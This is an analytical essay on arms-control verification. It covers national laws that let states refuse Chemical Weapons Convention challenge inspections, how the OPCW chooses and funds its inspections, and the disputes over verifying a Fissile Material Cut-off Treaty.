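The argument that the United States has already breached the convention rests on two other articles. Article VII requires each party to adopt the measures necessary to carry out its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets the President ignore one of them. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it is joining. The United States therefore could not have attached section 307 to its ratification, but Congress achieved much the same result through domestic law.

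However, Article IX obliges a state to permit an inspection only once someone has requested it, and no one has requested one. Under section 307 the President "may" refuse an inspection, so every President is also free to comply. Defenders can add that the section only allows what a President could do anyway, since any government can turn inspectors away at the airport. The act may even help by giving the decision to the President alone, rather than to whichever official runs the site.

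The defenders of section 307 are probably right about Article IX, which a state breaches by refusing an inspection. But their claim that the section changes nothing is true only of a President's physical ability to refuse. In American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so a President who invoked section 307 could claim to be following the law with Congress's prior approval. Without it, he would have to defend an open violation at home as well as abroad.

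The section also gives other governments less reason to accept unconditional inspections requested by the United States, which has reserved a right to refuse them. India passed a similar law two years later, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*. Section 4 lets the government deny an inspection that it considers against India's national security or economic interests. The economic ground goes beyond the American text and has no basis in the convention, which lets a state protect commercial secrets during an inspection but not turn inspectors away to protect its economy.

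The Indian power is narrower in another respect, because it covers only a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility". Taken literally, that term excludes ordinary factories but includes the places inspectors would most need to see. The act also makes the convention law in India, overriding any conflicting law, but the next section lets the government refuse inspections. As in the United States, only the government can use the exemption. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention warns companies that refusing or obstructing an inspection is an offence.

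The Indian act does not mention the American one, so the resemblance is only circumstantial evidence of copying. Either way, the United States could hardly object to the Indian act. If all 193 parties passed such laws, challenge inspections would take place only where governments allowed them.

### Why no one has asked for a challenge inspection

No challenge inspection had taken place by 2025, and no party is known to have requested one. About 6,600 routine inspections took place between April 1997 and October 2017, according to Greengarden's 2020 article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW has rehearsed challenge inspections, including in a 2001 trial in the United States.

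Parties have not requested challenge inspections even when they suspected others of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has publicly accused Iran, Russia and Syria of violations. In October 2021, 45 parties used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, but they did not then request an inspection.

Syria would have been the obvious first place for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in September 2013. By early 2019, researchers cited by Greengarden had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in its civil war and attributed about 98% of them to Bashar al-Assad's government. On 7 April 2018, an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including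 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They had to know the sites' exact coordinates to bomb them, so they could easily have drawn a perimeter. An inspection at short notice would also have improved on the checks that the OPCW was already making at Barzah twice a year on the Executive Council's orders. The OPCW notified Syria of the first check on 19 January 2017, but Syria postponed it on security grounds and admitted the inspectors on 25 February, more than five weeks later. The inspectors did not see every area, although the Council had called for unfettered access.

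A challenge inspection would have cut the five weeks to five days at most. Greengarden expected Syria to propose a much narrower perimeter, but the convention would not have allowed that. Syria's government also had no agreed right to refuse the inspection.

But the inspectors might well have found nothing. The OPCW had found no chemicals on the convention's lists in its most recent samples from Barzah, taken in November 2017. Most of the chemical attacks in Syria used chlorine, which is not on the lists because industry needs it. It counts as a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. Under managed access a state may limit sample analysis to the listed chemicals, so Syria could have prevented inspectors from testing for the chemical weapon it used most. Even if inspectors had found cylinders of chlorine, they would still have had to show that the chlorine was meant for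 use as a weapon.

An inspection that found nothing could have done more harm than no inspection. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, it would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". She was talking about investigations of alleged attacks, but the risk is at least as great when one government has publicly accused another and named the suspect building.

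Governments also had less confrontational options. In 2014 the OPCW had set up a fact-finding mission for Syria, which could investigate attacks without a formal accusation by another state. A team from the mission went to Syria after the Douma attack, but explosives, a hostile crowd and other dangers kept it out of the town for almost a week. The mission concluded that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

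The mission had no mandate to name the attacker. The convention also does not require the OPCW to do so when it investigates under Article X, which is meant for states that have come under chemical attack and ask for help. Under Article IX, inspectors do examine whether a state party has used chemical weapons (International Peace Institute, 2017). The parties could have closed this gap by using Article IX, but in June 2018 they instead gave the OPCW's staff a new power to identify attackers in Syria. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack.

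That choice suggests that governments are more willing to let an international body accuse a state than to do it themselves. A government that wants a challenge inspection has to put its name to the request, and the Council may afterwards consider whether it abused its right. It also has to expect a request in return. Had Washington challenged Syria in 2018, Syria or its ally Russia could have requested an inspection of an American military site, and the President would have had to choose between admitting the inspectors and using section 307 to refuse them.

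## Which states receive chemical weapons inspections

No government has asked for a challenge inspection, so OPCW inspectors have spent most of their time watching eight states destroy their declared chemical weapons and visiting civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. Most of the destruction they watched was in Russia and the United States, and it kept them at a site for months or years. Inspectors are likely to visit most chemical plants only once in a generation, for a few days.

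### Watching states destroy their stockpiles

The eight states that declared chemical weapons were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely reported to be South Korea. Together they declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the OPCW's report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, which made up more than nine tenths of the total.

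The convention requires inspectors to verify destruction in person and with instruments on site. Inspectors compared the stocks with the declaration, confirmed the type and amount of agent entering the destruction plant, and checked that the process destroyed all of it. They stayed for as long as the plant was running. A team of five working at one plant all year would use 1,825 inspector-days, more than half of the 3,530 that the OPCW used on all its work worldwide in 2024. Russia built seven destruction plants and the United States destroyed its stocks at nine sites, though not all of them operated at the same time.

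Articles IV and V of the convention make each state pay for destroying its own weapons and weapons factories. The state must also pay for the OPCW's verification of that work, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, by contrast, the agency pays for its inspectors. In their 2026–27 budget decision, the members of the OPCW (2025) urged states that still owed money for OPCW verification to pay immediately.

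Washington and Moscow had meant to avoid part of this burden. In 1990 they agreed to inspect each other's destruction of chemical weapons, and the convention lets the OPCW reduce its own checks where such an agreement is in effect. The 1990 agreement never entered into force, so both states had to accept full OPCW inspections.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The OPCW confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States, the last declared possessor, had done the same, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Fourteen states had declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses, and the OPCW still visits some of the converted ones.

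These totals cover only what states declared. Syria had officially destroyed its whole stock, but the OPCW never accepted its declaration as complete. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that more than 100 sites in Syria might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025, after the Assad government fell. When they went to a military base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, Syrian officials told them the cylinders had been removed, reportedly to a scrapyard.

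### Choosing which chemical plants to visit

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, which have almost no peaceful use outside research and medicine. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, many of them used to make Schedule 1 agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. States must also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

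The table combines site numbers from the OPCW's report for 2024 with the inspection counts for 2025 that the Director-General gave the Council.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | States with such sites | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Inspector-days in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 11 | 229 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 49 | 755 |
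| Schedule 3 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 10 | 98 |
| Other production facilities | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 130 | 1,141 |
| Total | 5,072 | 80 | 200 | 200 | 2,223 |

At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 1 site would be inspected every two and a half years on average, a Schedule 2 site every five or six years, and one of the other production facilities every 32 years. The rules are also stricter for the more dangerous chemicals. A plant that makes more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical, which ranges from 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year depending on the chemical, must receive an initial inspection within a year of its first declaration, according to India's National Authority for the CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site, and 120 hours for the rest.

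The convention's Verification Annex limits how many inspections a state can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities combined. The limit is three plus 5% of the state's declared sites of those kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 10 such sites can receive three inspections, and a state with 100 can receive eight. The limit reaches its maximum of 20 at 340 sites.

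Within these limits, the OPCW chooses sites by a weighted random draw. The convention bases the weights on "equitable geographical distribution" and the information the OPCW holds about each plant (both quoted in Sengupta 2018), as well as proposals from member states. It does not define an equitable distribution, and the definition chosen greatly affects how often inspectors visit a particular plant.

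Inspections of other production facilities began in 2000. According to an OPCW presentation on selection methods, the OPCW at first gave every state the same chance of selection by drawing a state and then a plant within it. Under that rule, each of the 80 states with eligible plants could have expected 1.7 of the 137 inspections in 2024, whether it had 10 plants or 400. The table compares this with a draw that gives every plant the same chance, and with the most inspections the convention would allow.

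| Rule | Visits a year, 10 plants | Visits a year, 400 plants | Chance of a visit to a given plant within ten years, 10 plants | Same chance, 400 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has the same chance | 1.7 | 1.7 | 85% | 4% |
| Every plant has the same chance | 0.3 | 12.3 | 27% | 27% |
| Most visits the convention allows | 3 | 20 | 97% | 40% |

If every state had the same chance of inspection, a plant in the smaller country would be inspected 40 times as often as one in the larger country, and a cheater in the larger country would very probably go undetected for a decade. Even the convention's maximum favours the larger country, because it is capped at 20 inspections.

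Later methods take account of how many plants a state has and how relevant they are to weapons. The Director-General introduced the current method, described in a note to members (OPCW, 2011), and the OPCW has used it since 2012. It divides uninspected plants into three pools and puts previously inspected plants in a fourth. For 2015, the OPCW reserved 20% of inspections under this method for repeat visits and drew the rest at random, taking 85% from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C. With 137 inspections, that would mean about 27 repeat visits, 94 from pool A, 11 from B and five or six from C. Pool A presumably holds the plants the OPCW considers most relevant.

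The Executive Council has also set a guideline that inspections should take place in at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the states with industrial sites open to inspection. The OPCW (2020) found that it had "just about" reached the lower target in 2019, when 37 states received inspections of other production facilities. The OPCW (2021) reported that the plan for 2020 covered 46 states, but inspectors carried out only 55 of its 169 inspections. The selections for 2021 and 2022 met the lower target but missed the preferred one. The 2022 result overstates coverage, because the OPCW (2023) based it on 162 inspections when the budget allowed for 110. The 200 industry inspections in 2025 took place in 39 states, just under half of the 80 that had eligible sites in 2024.

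### Inspections since the last stockpile

Inspectors now spend most of their time on industry, which accounted for 63% of inspector-days in 2024. That year, 200 of the 229 inspections were at industrial sites and 29 concerned chemical weapons. Non-routine missions, such as those to Syria and Ukraine, took 820 inspector-days, or 23%, and the remaining weapons work took 14%.

Much of that remaining weapons work takes place in countries that declared no stockpile. In 2024 inspectors made 13 visits to China to check munitions that Japan had abandoned there, and six visits to check old weapons in Europe and Canada. Japan is responsible for destroying the munitions it abandoned, and by the end of January 2026 it had reported destroying 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. Inspectors still visited the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky four times in 2024 to watch the disposal of leftover weapon parts,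 and made their last visit there in October 2025. They also inspected a converted weapons factory in Russia that winter.

Industrial inspections have not replaced the lost destruction work. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year during the pandemic and recovered to 200 by 2024. Members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

The source of the money has changed too. The OPCW expects possessors to reimburse only about €248,000 of verification costs in 2026, or 0.3% of its €82.9 million budget. Nearly all the rest comes from annual dues based on each country's means, so the United States owes the most. By October 2026 it had paid only 20% of its €17 million share, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

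Members had failed to pay about €20 million in total, and the United States owed roughly two thirds of it. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). A great power can therefore reduce inspections everywhere by not paying its dues, even if it never refuses an inspector.

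### The dispute over plants that make no listed chemicals

Industrial countries generally want inspectors to visit more of the other production facilities because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. A plant with flexible equipment that already handles phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compounds would need less adaptation than most to make nerve or mustard agents. These facilities also make up 88% of the sites that inspectors may visit, but few are inspected. Sengupta notes that the OPCW had inspected 521 of more than 4,560 by the end of 2007. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government called industry verification a "cornerstone" of the convention and welcomed the return to 241 inspections. Most of the extra visits would probably go to other production facilities, which accounted for 169 of the 241 inspections planned for 2019.

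Many developing countries, through the Non-Aligned Movement, argue that the OPCW should give priority to plants with the most dangerous chemicals and inspect plants that make no listed chemicals last. The OPCW inspected about 67 of these unlisted-chemical plants, known as other production facilities, a year between 2000 and 2007, and by 2019 they accounted for 70% of its industrial inspections. Eighty states have such plants open to inspection, but only 24 have Schedule 2 sites and 31 have Schedule 3 sites. Shifting inspections from listed to unlisted chemicals therefore sends inspectors to many countries with small chemical industries that would otherwise receive few visits or none.

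India has a large chemical industry and receives many inspections. Its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counted 383 up to June 2024, 217 of them at other chemical production facilities. In 2023 India received 22 inspections, about 11% of the world total, including 15 at these facilities. At the worldwide rate for 2024, 15 visits would be normal for a country with nearly 500 such plants, so the count alone does not show that the OPCW treats India unfairly.

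The United States and Switzerland tried to settle the question of geographical distribution with a proposal to weight the draw by the number of plants each country declared. This would have moved inspections from countries with small industries to those with larger ones, without overwhelming the countries with the most plants. It would have corrected the worst feature of the original draw, and its protection for the largest industries also suited the United States. The US Embassy in The Hague (2004), which described the proposal in a cable to Washington that later leaked, reported that a workshop had helped delegates understand the issue but that serious political disagreements remained.

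The objection to giving every state the same chance of selection was sound, and later selection methods partly met it. The broader objection that these plants receive too many visits is weaker. Their share of industrial inspections fell to 65% in 2025. A visit to one of them took about eight inspector-days in 2024, compared with 18 at a Schedule 2 site, so they accounted for only half of the inspector-days spent on industry. If inspectors ignored them, a government could hide production at any of 4,441 sites, knowing that no routine inspection would find it.

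The inspection results give the critics a better argument. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance in their 200 industrial inspections in 2024. In 108 cases they recommended that the state supply more information in its declarations, and they found three of the other production facilities ineligible because of declaration errors. In 2023, 567 of the 807 larger shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states showed discrepancies in the declarations. Most of these are probably clerical errors, but they concern chemicals that the convention treats as more dangerous, and following them up would also require staff.

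### Why two great powers carried the heaviest burden

From 1997 until Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017, Russia and the United States almost certainly had more OPCW inspectors on their territory, for longer, than any other state. The evidence is indirect because the OPCW's annual report gives inspection totals by type of site rather than by country. It consists of the weapons' locations and the rule that inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it is running.

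Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no state from inspection for having the weapons it covers. Great powers had the most to open to inspectors and the most to pay for because they held the largest stocks, not because the convention singled them out. Albania admitted inspectors on the same terms for its few tonnes.

The burden was also easier for the two to accept than one would expect from the number of inspector-days. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the convention existed. Inspectors at a destruction plant watched obsolete munitions go into a furnace or chemical reactor at a site the government had prepared for them, and learned little about weapons the armed forces still wanted. The United States kept its power to refuse inspectors at other sites. It might well have resisted a permanent international presence at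 sites where it was making weapons it meant to keep.

China declared no stockpile, so it never had stockpile inspections for weapons of its own. Now that the Russian and American stockpiles are gone, industry inspections make up most routine inspections in all three countries. Each can receive at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities, the same limit that applies to any country with at least 340 such plants.

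## What a ban on producing fissile material would verify, and in which states

Russia and the United States accepted the same chemical weapons inspections as Albania partly because they had decided to give up those weapons. No nuclear-weapon state has decided to give up its nuclear arsenal. A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) would let these states keep their weapons but ban them from producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) for new ones.

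Nuclear-armed states that joined the treaty would come under a ban that non-nuclear-weapon states already observe. The treaty would also undercut the usual argument for light inspections in nuclear-weapon states, because a secret enrichment plant would be as much a violation in Russia or the United States as in Iran.

### The Shannon mandate

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament then asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find terms on which its members would negotiate. In March 1995 *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out an agreed mandate for a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". Governments still treat this text, known as the Shannon mandate, as the basis for any negotiation.

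Shannon obtained agreement by leaving the hardest question open. Delegations disagreed over whether the mandate covered only future production or also material that states had already made. He recorded that any delegation could raise either issue once talks began. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, wrote that the mandate "fudged the issue".

He did not define "non-discriminatory" either. Experts from 25 governments discussed the term in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015). They agreed that a treaty would be non-discriminatory if its obligations applied equally to all parties, and most accepted that inspectors could use different methods at different facilities. Some also wanted the treaty to correct the unequal safeguards under the NPT. Others denied that the NPT was unfair, or argued that a treaty meant to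 offset another treaty's inequalities would itself discriminate.

### Old stocks and new production

One dispute is whether the treaty should cover fissile material that exists when it takes effect. Supporters of including stocks argue that banning only new production does little when some states already hold enough for thousands of weapons, and gives states with small stocks little reason to join. Opponents say the mandate concerns only production, and that nobody could verify declarations reaching back to the 1940s.

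Declarations of past production would be hard to verify. Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of plutonium over forty years and its records are accurate to 2%. The uncertainty is two tonnes, or 250 significant quantities at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each, so an honest government could look as if it were hiding enough plutonium for 250 bombs. Some of the UN experts feared that this would lead to unfounded accusations, while others thought that even imperfect declarations would build trust and give inspectors a baseline.

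A ban could cover existing stocks without requiring inspectors to open warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2009), a group of independent experts, described one option in which states would promise not to use existing non-weapon material in weapons. The promise would cover civilian stocks, material that governments had declared surplus to military needs, and uranium set aside for naval reactors. Many of the UN experts wanted inspectors to check that civilian stocks were not used in weapons. A few warned that binding rules on surplus military material could lead governments to stop declaring any.

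### Focused and comprehensive checks

The other dispute is about how much of a state's nuclear industry to inspect. Focused verification would concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants, the only places where a state can produce material directly usable in weapons, and would follow the newly made material wherever the state processes, stores or uses it. Comprehensive verification would also cover most or all of the remaining civilian industry, including power reactors and their used fuel, as safeguards already do in non-nuclear-weapon states.

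The two disputes are independent, since a treaty could require seals on existing plutonium, inspections of every power station, or both.

Advocates of focused checks argue that inspectors should watch reprocessing plants, because used fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker without one. In August 2006, however, Tariq Rauf, the IAEA's head of verification policy, told the Conference on Disarmament that checks on anything less than a state's whole fuel cycle could not give the same assurance as comprehensive safeguards (*Final Record of the One Thousand and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting*, 2006). He added that cheaper designs would give much less assurance unless inspectors also had the authority and means to look for undeclared plants.

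Whether inspectors may search for secret plants probably matters more than the number of reactors they inspect. A state that wanted to break the ban would be unlikely to do so at a declared plant full of cameras. Leaving out the power stations would do little harm if inspectors were allowed to search for secret plants, but without such searches, even inspecting every power station would miss the most obvious way to cheat. Most of the UN experts wanted provisions for non-routine inspections, including challenge inspections, though a few thought inspectors should check only declared production.

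A third choice, the definition of fissile material, could reduce the burden without appearing to. A few UN experts proposed counting only uranium enriched to at least 90% and plutonium containing more than 95% plutonium-239. The treaty would then not cover uranium enriched to 85%, which can still make a bomb. Many experts rejected the idea because it would encourage states to produce such material. The main alternatives were the IAEA's category of material directly usable in weapons, which starts at 20% enrichment, and its wider category that includes low-enriched uranium. With the wider definition, even a focused treaty would cover ordinary fuel plants.

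### One nuclear-weapon state under each design

A hypothetical nuclear-weapon state has two working enrichment plants, one reprocessing plant, 50 power reactors, a submarine fuel factory and several closed military plants. Before the treaty, it made ten tonnes of plutonium. Six are in its weapons programme and four are in civilian storage. The table is based on a treaty that defines fissile material as material directly usable in weapons.

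| What the state has | Focused checks | Comprehensive checks |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Inspected | Inspected |
| Newly made plutonium and highly enriched uranium for civilian use | Followed until used up | Followed until used up |
| 50 power reactors and their used fuel | Mostly not inspected | Inspected |
| Plants that prepare uranium for enrichment | Not inspected | Inspected |
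| Closed military plants | Checked to confirm they stay closed | Checked to confirm they stay closed |
| Newly made submarine fuel | Limited checks | Limited checks |
| Four tonnes of old civilian plutonium | Only if the treaty covers stocks | Only if the treaty covers stocks |
| Six tonnes of old military plutonium | Outside the weapons themselves, and only if the treaty covers stocks | Outside the weapons themselves, and only if the treaty covers stocks |

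If the treaty left out the four tonnes of civilian plutonium, the government could move them into weapons without producing anything. Modern warheads probably need 3 to 4 kg of plutonium each, according to Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko (2017), in *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty*, so four tonnes would be enough for at least 1,000. Rauf made the same point in 2006. Checking only production could not show that a weapons stockpile had stopped growing, because a state could also add imports or civilian material to it.

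Nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from safeguards under their voluntary offers, but the treaty would probably remove that right for the material it covered. The UN experts strongly supported making verification a "one-way street", so that a government could not take material back once it was under the treaty. This could matter more than any increase in inspections, because inspectors would for the first time be monitoring material that these states had no right to reclaim for weapons.

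Published estimates of the resources needed for verification are weak. The Brookhaven figure of 35,000 person-days a year assumed checks on all nuclear material in eight nuclear-armed states, so it best fits a comprehensive treaty that also covered stocks. The IAEA prepared its own estimates, but Rauf said these relied largely on published literature because the agency lacked the information it needed about military plants.

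The IAEA's inspection figures for 2018 allow a rough comparison for the imaginary state. Three enrichment plants in nuclear-weapon states took 290 person-days of inspection that year, so two plants would need about 190. Japan's average was 11 person-days per facility, which would add about 550 for the 50 reactors. That probably overstates the effort for reactors, because Japan's average includes more demanding plants. Neither number includes the reprocessing plant, a type of facility that the IAEA says is the most expensive to safeguard. Focused checks would clearly take less inspection effort, but a single large reprocessing plant could cancel out much of the reduction.

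### Submarine fuel and old military plants

The treaty would ban production only for weapons, so a state could go on enriching uranium for naval reactors. Inspectors would have to confirm that the uranium went into reactors without learning how the navy builds them. The UN experts discussed a "black box" approach, in which inspectors check what enters and leaves the secret part of the process but do not go inside.

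Suppose 1,000 kg of uranium-235 enters the fuel factory in a year, and the state declares that 980 kg left in sealed reactor cores and 20 kg as scrap. Inspectors can weigh the scrap and count the cores. If they may not measure what the cores contain, they must accept the 980 kg figure, and an overstatement of less than 3% would hide 25 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. An information barrier, which measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes a test, might reduce that uncertainty.

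Some experts suggested borrowing from paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement, which Australia may soon use for its submarines. That would put the American and Australian navies under similar rules, though only for new fuel. If the treaty left out existing stocks, a state with a large reserve of highly enriched uranium could fuel its submarines from it for years without any checks.

In an enrichment plant that once made highly enriched uranium for bombs, traces of it remain everywhere, so a positive swipe sample would not prove that the plant had made more since the ban. Inspectors would have to rely more on weighing and measuring cylinders of uranium, on cameras, and on unannounced visits to the enrichment halls.

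The same history makes secret plants harder to find. Reprocessing releases gases and particles that can settle far from the plant, but Rauf said that particles from enrichment may not travel far and that modern enrichment plants are small and need little electricity. A sample from near an old weapons site could contain uranium from 1960 or from last year. Laboratories can sometimes date nuclear material, but some of the UN experts doubted that sampling would reveal much in states with a long history of production.

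### How much missing material should count

Even if inspectors visited the same kinds of plant in every state, governments would have to agree on how small a loss inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA adopted its thresholds, called significant quantities, in 1977 with a state's first bomb in mind. Podvig and colleagues point out that there are reasons to change them in either direction for nuclear-armed states. The thresholds could be lower because these states know how to make a bomb with less material, or higher because one extra bomb hardly changes their military strength.

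If a reprocessing plant separates five tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could miss 50 kg. That is enough for at least twelve modern warheads, which would be an arsenal for a state without nuclear weapons. The same amount would add less than 0.1% to the United States' plutonium outside safeguards, which was an estimated 85.6 tonnes in 2017.

The 1977 figures are hard to meet anywhere. Reprocessing plants and others that handle nuclear material in loose form in Japan, France and Britain have had trouble accounting for it under IAEA or Euratom checks, and the problems usually took a long time to find and resolve. Plants not designed for inspection would do worse. The IAEA appears to have adapted its usual criteria to the design of the enrichment plants that Russia supplied to China. Podvig and colleagues also cite evidence that safeguards in nuclear-armed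 states may be less rigorous in practice even where the formal procedures are identical, though they find it hard to judge how serious this is.

Using the same figures everywhere would waste some effort in the largest nuclear powers, but it would still be the better rule. A higher threshold for nuclear-armed states would bring back the inequality that the treaty was supposed to end, this time through a technical annex. It would also be too loose for states with small arsenals. North Korea had an estimated 30 kg of separated plutonium in 2017, so an extra 50 kg would have more than doubled its stock.

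### What the governments want

According to the Acronym Institute, in the 1990s the five nuclear-weapon states, India and Israel wanted the treaty to cover only future production, while Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted it to cover existing stocks too. The table lists the 2017 estimates of each state's unsafeguarded material beside its 2025 vote at the UN General Assembly, which was only on whether to keep the treaty on the Assembly's agenda.

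| State | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) | Vote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 180 | Abstained |
| United States | 599 | 85.6 | Abstained |
| France | 26 | 7 | In favour |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 | 3.2 | In favour |
| China | 18 | 1.8 | Abstained |
| India | 3.2 | 5.7 | In favour |
| Pakistan | 3.1 | 0.2 | Against |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Abstained |
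| North Korea | 0 | 0.03 | Abstained |

The United States has changed its position more than any other country. It backed a verifiable treaty in the 1990s, but in July 2004 the administration of George W. Bush announced that effective verification was not achievable. It argued that inspections strict enough to work would cost too much and could expose vital secrets. The draft treaty it presented in May 2006 provided for no international inspectors and left each party to monitor the others by its own means.

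The argument had some merit, because a swipe sample can prove little at an old weapons site. But when Rauf addressed the Conference three months later, the IAEA was already inspecting enrichment plants in China and Britain, and he said the agency's arrangements met their objectives while protecting sensitive technology. The American draft would also have left the inequality almost unchanged. Japan's enrichment plants would have stayed under inspection because of the NPT, while American plants would have been subject to the same ban without inspectors.

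President Obama reversed the policy in April 2009, when he called for a treaty that would verifiably end production. BASIC (2013), a British-American security think tank, describes the 2006 draft as rescinded. UNIDIR's *A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2010) records that on 29 May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to begin negotiations. The talks never started because Pakistan used the consensus rule to block them.

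Pakistan objects that a ban on production alone would preserve India's advantage. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly that such a treaty would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" and be "cost-free for its proponents", according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The complaint resembles the one that non-nuclear-weapon states make about the NPT, and the plutonium figures for the two countries support it. But counting existing stocks would not reduce India's lead unless the treaty also required reductions. Meanwhile, Pakistan is probably still producing material itself.

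India voted in favour in 2025, although it too is thought to be producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. These positions are compatible, since a country can support a treaty that it doesn't expect to bind it soon.

Britain and France want negotiations to begin and have stopped producing fissile material for weapons. Focused checks would change the least for them, because outside inspectors already visit their civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants. Russia said in 2025 that the idea had become "to a considerable extent obsolete" but that it would join talks if others agreed to hold them.

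China supports a treaty in principle, but insists that it be negotiated only in the Conference on Disarmament and with the participation of "all key stakeholders", which in practice gives Pakistan a veto. Unlike the other four nuclear-weapon states, China has never declared a moratorium on producing material for weapons, though outside analysts generally think it isn't producing any now. The US Defense Department expects two new Chinese fast reactors to restore the country's ability to make weapons-grade plutonium. China is expanding its arsenal from a fairly small stock, so it has more to lose from a cut-off than Russia or the United States, which may explain some of its caution.

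Podvig and colleagues report that many governments favour extending comprehensive safeguards to every party. Some of the UN experts also wanted to make the Additional Protocol compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states. Unless the nuclear-armed states accepted equivalent checks, a treaty meant to equalise burdens would then place a new one on the states that already carry most of them.

### The expert groups and the present deadlock

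The group that unanimously adopted the 2015 report included experts from India and all five nuclear-weapon states, but none from Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The experts reached consensus by recording their disagreements rather than settling them, so on stocks and the extent of inspections the report describes what "some" and "others" believed.

They also discussed who would judge a permanent member of the Security Council that broke the ban, since it could veto any penalty there. One proposal was to write penalties into the treaty, such as suspending the violator from the treaty's decision-making bodies. Another was to give the treaty its own executive council instead of relying on the IAEA's Board, where the five nuclear-weapon states always sit.

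A second group of 25 countries, chaired by the Canadian ambassador Heidi Hulan, worked on possible treaty provisions in 2017 and 2018 and also reported by consensus. Hulan told Arms Control Today (*Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*) that there was "little more to be done on an FMCT other than to negotiate it", and she called for negotiations to start at once (UN Geneva, *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Expert Preparatory Group*). In *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, Meyer (2018) saw "little prospect for progress", and he has been right so far.

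In September 2025 ministers from a twelve-country group that Japan had assembled, including the United States, Britain and France, urged the Conference to begin negotiations without preconditions. The United States then abstained when the General Assembly voted 166 to 2, with nine abstentions, to keep the subject on its agenda. Iran joined Pakistan in voting against the decision. The Assembly last adopted a full resolution on the treaty in 2023, and as of October 2026 the treaty is still only a proposal.

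Four of the five nuclear-weapon states say they have already stopped producing material for weapons, so by signing a ban they would mainly give up their freedom from inspection. Until they sign, other governments have to judge such claims from outside. Most of what they know about North Korea's production, for instance, comes from satellite images of its Yongbyon nuclear centre, where analysts in 2025 saw signs of a working reactor and a probable reprocessing campaign.

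## Satellites and reciprocal inspections between great powers

The United States and the Soviet Union also relied on satellites when they first limited their own nuclear forces. The two agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 provided for no inspectors. Each side would use its own satellites and other national technical means to check the other's compliance.

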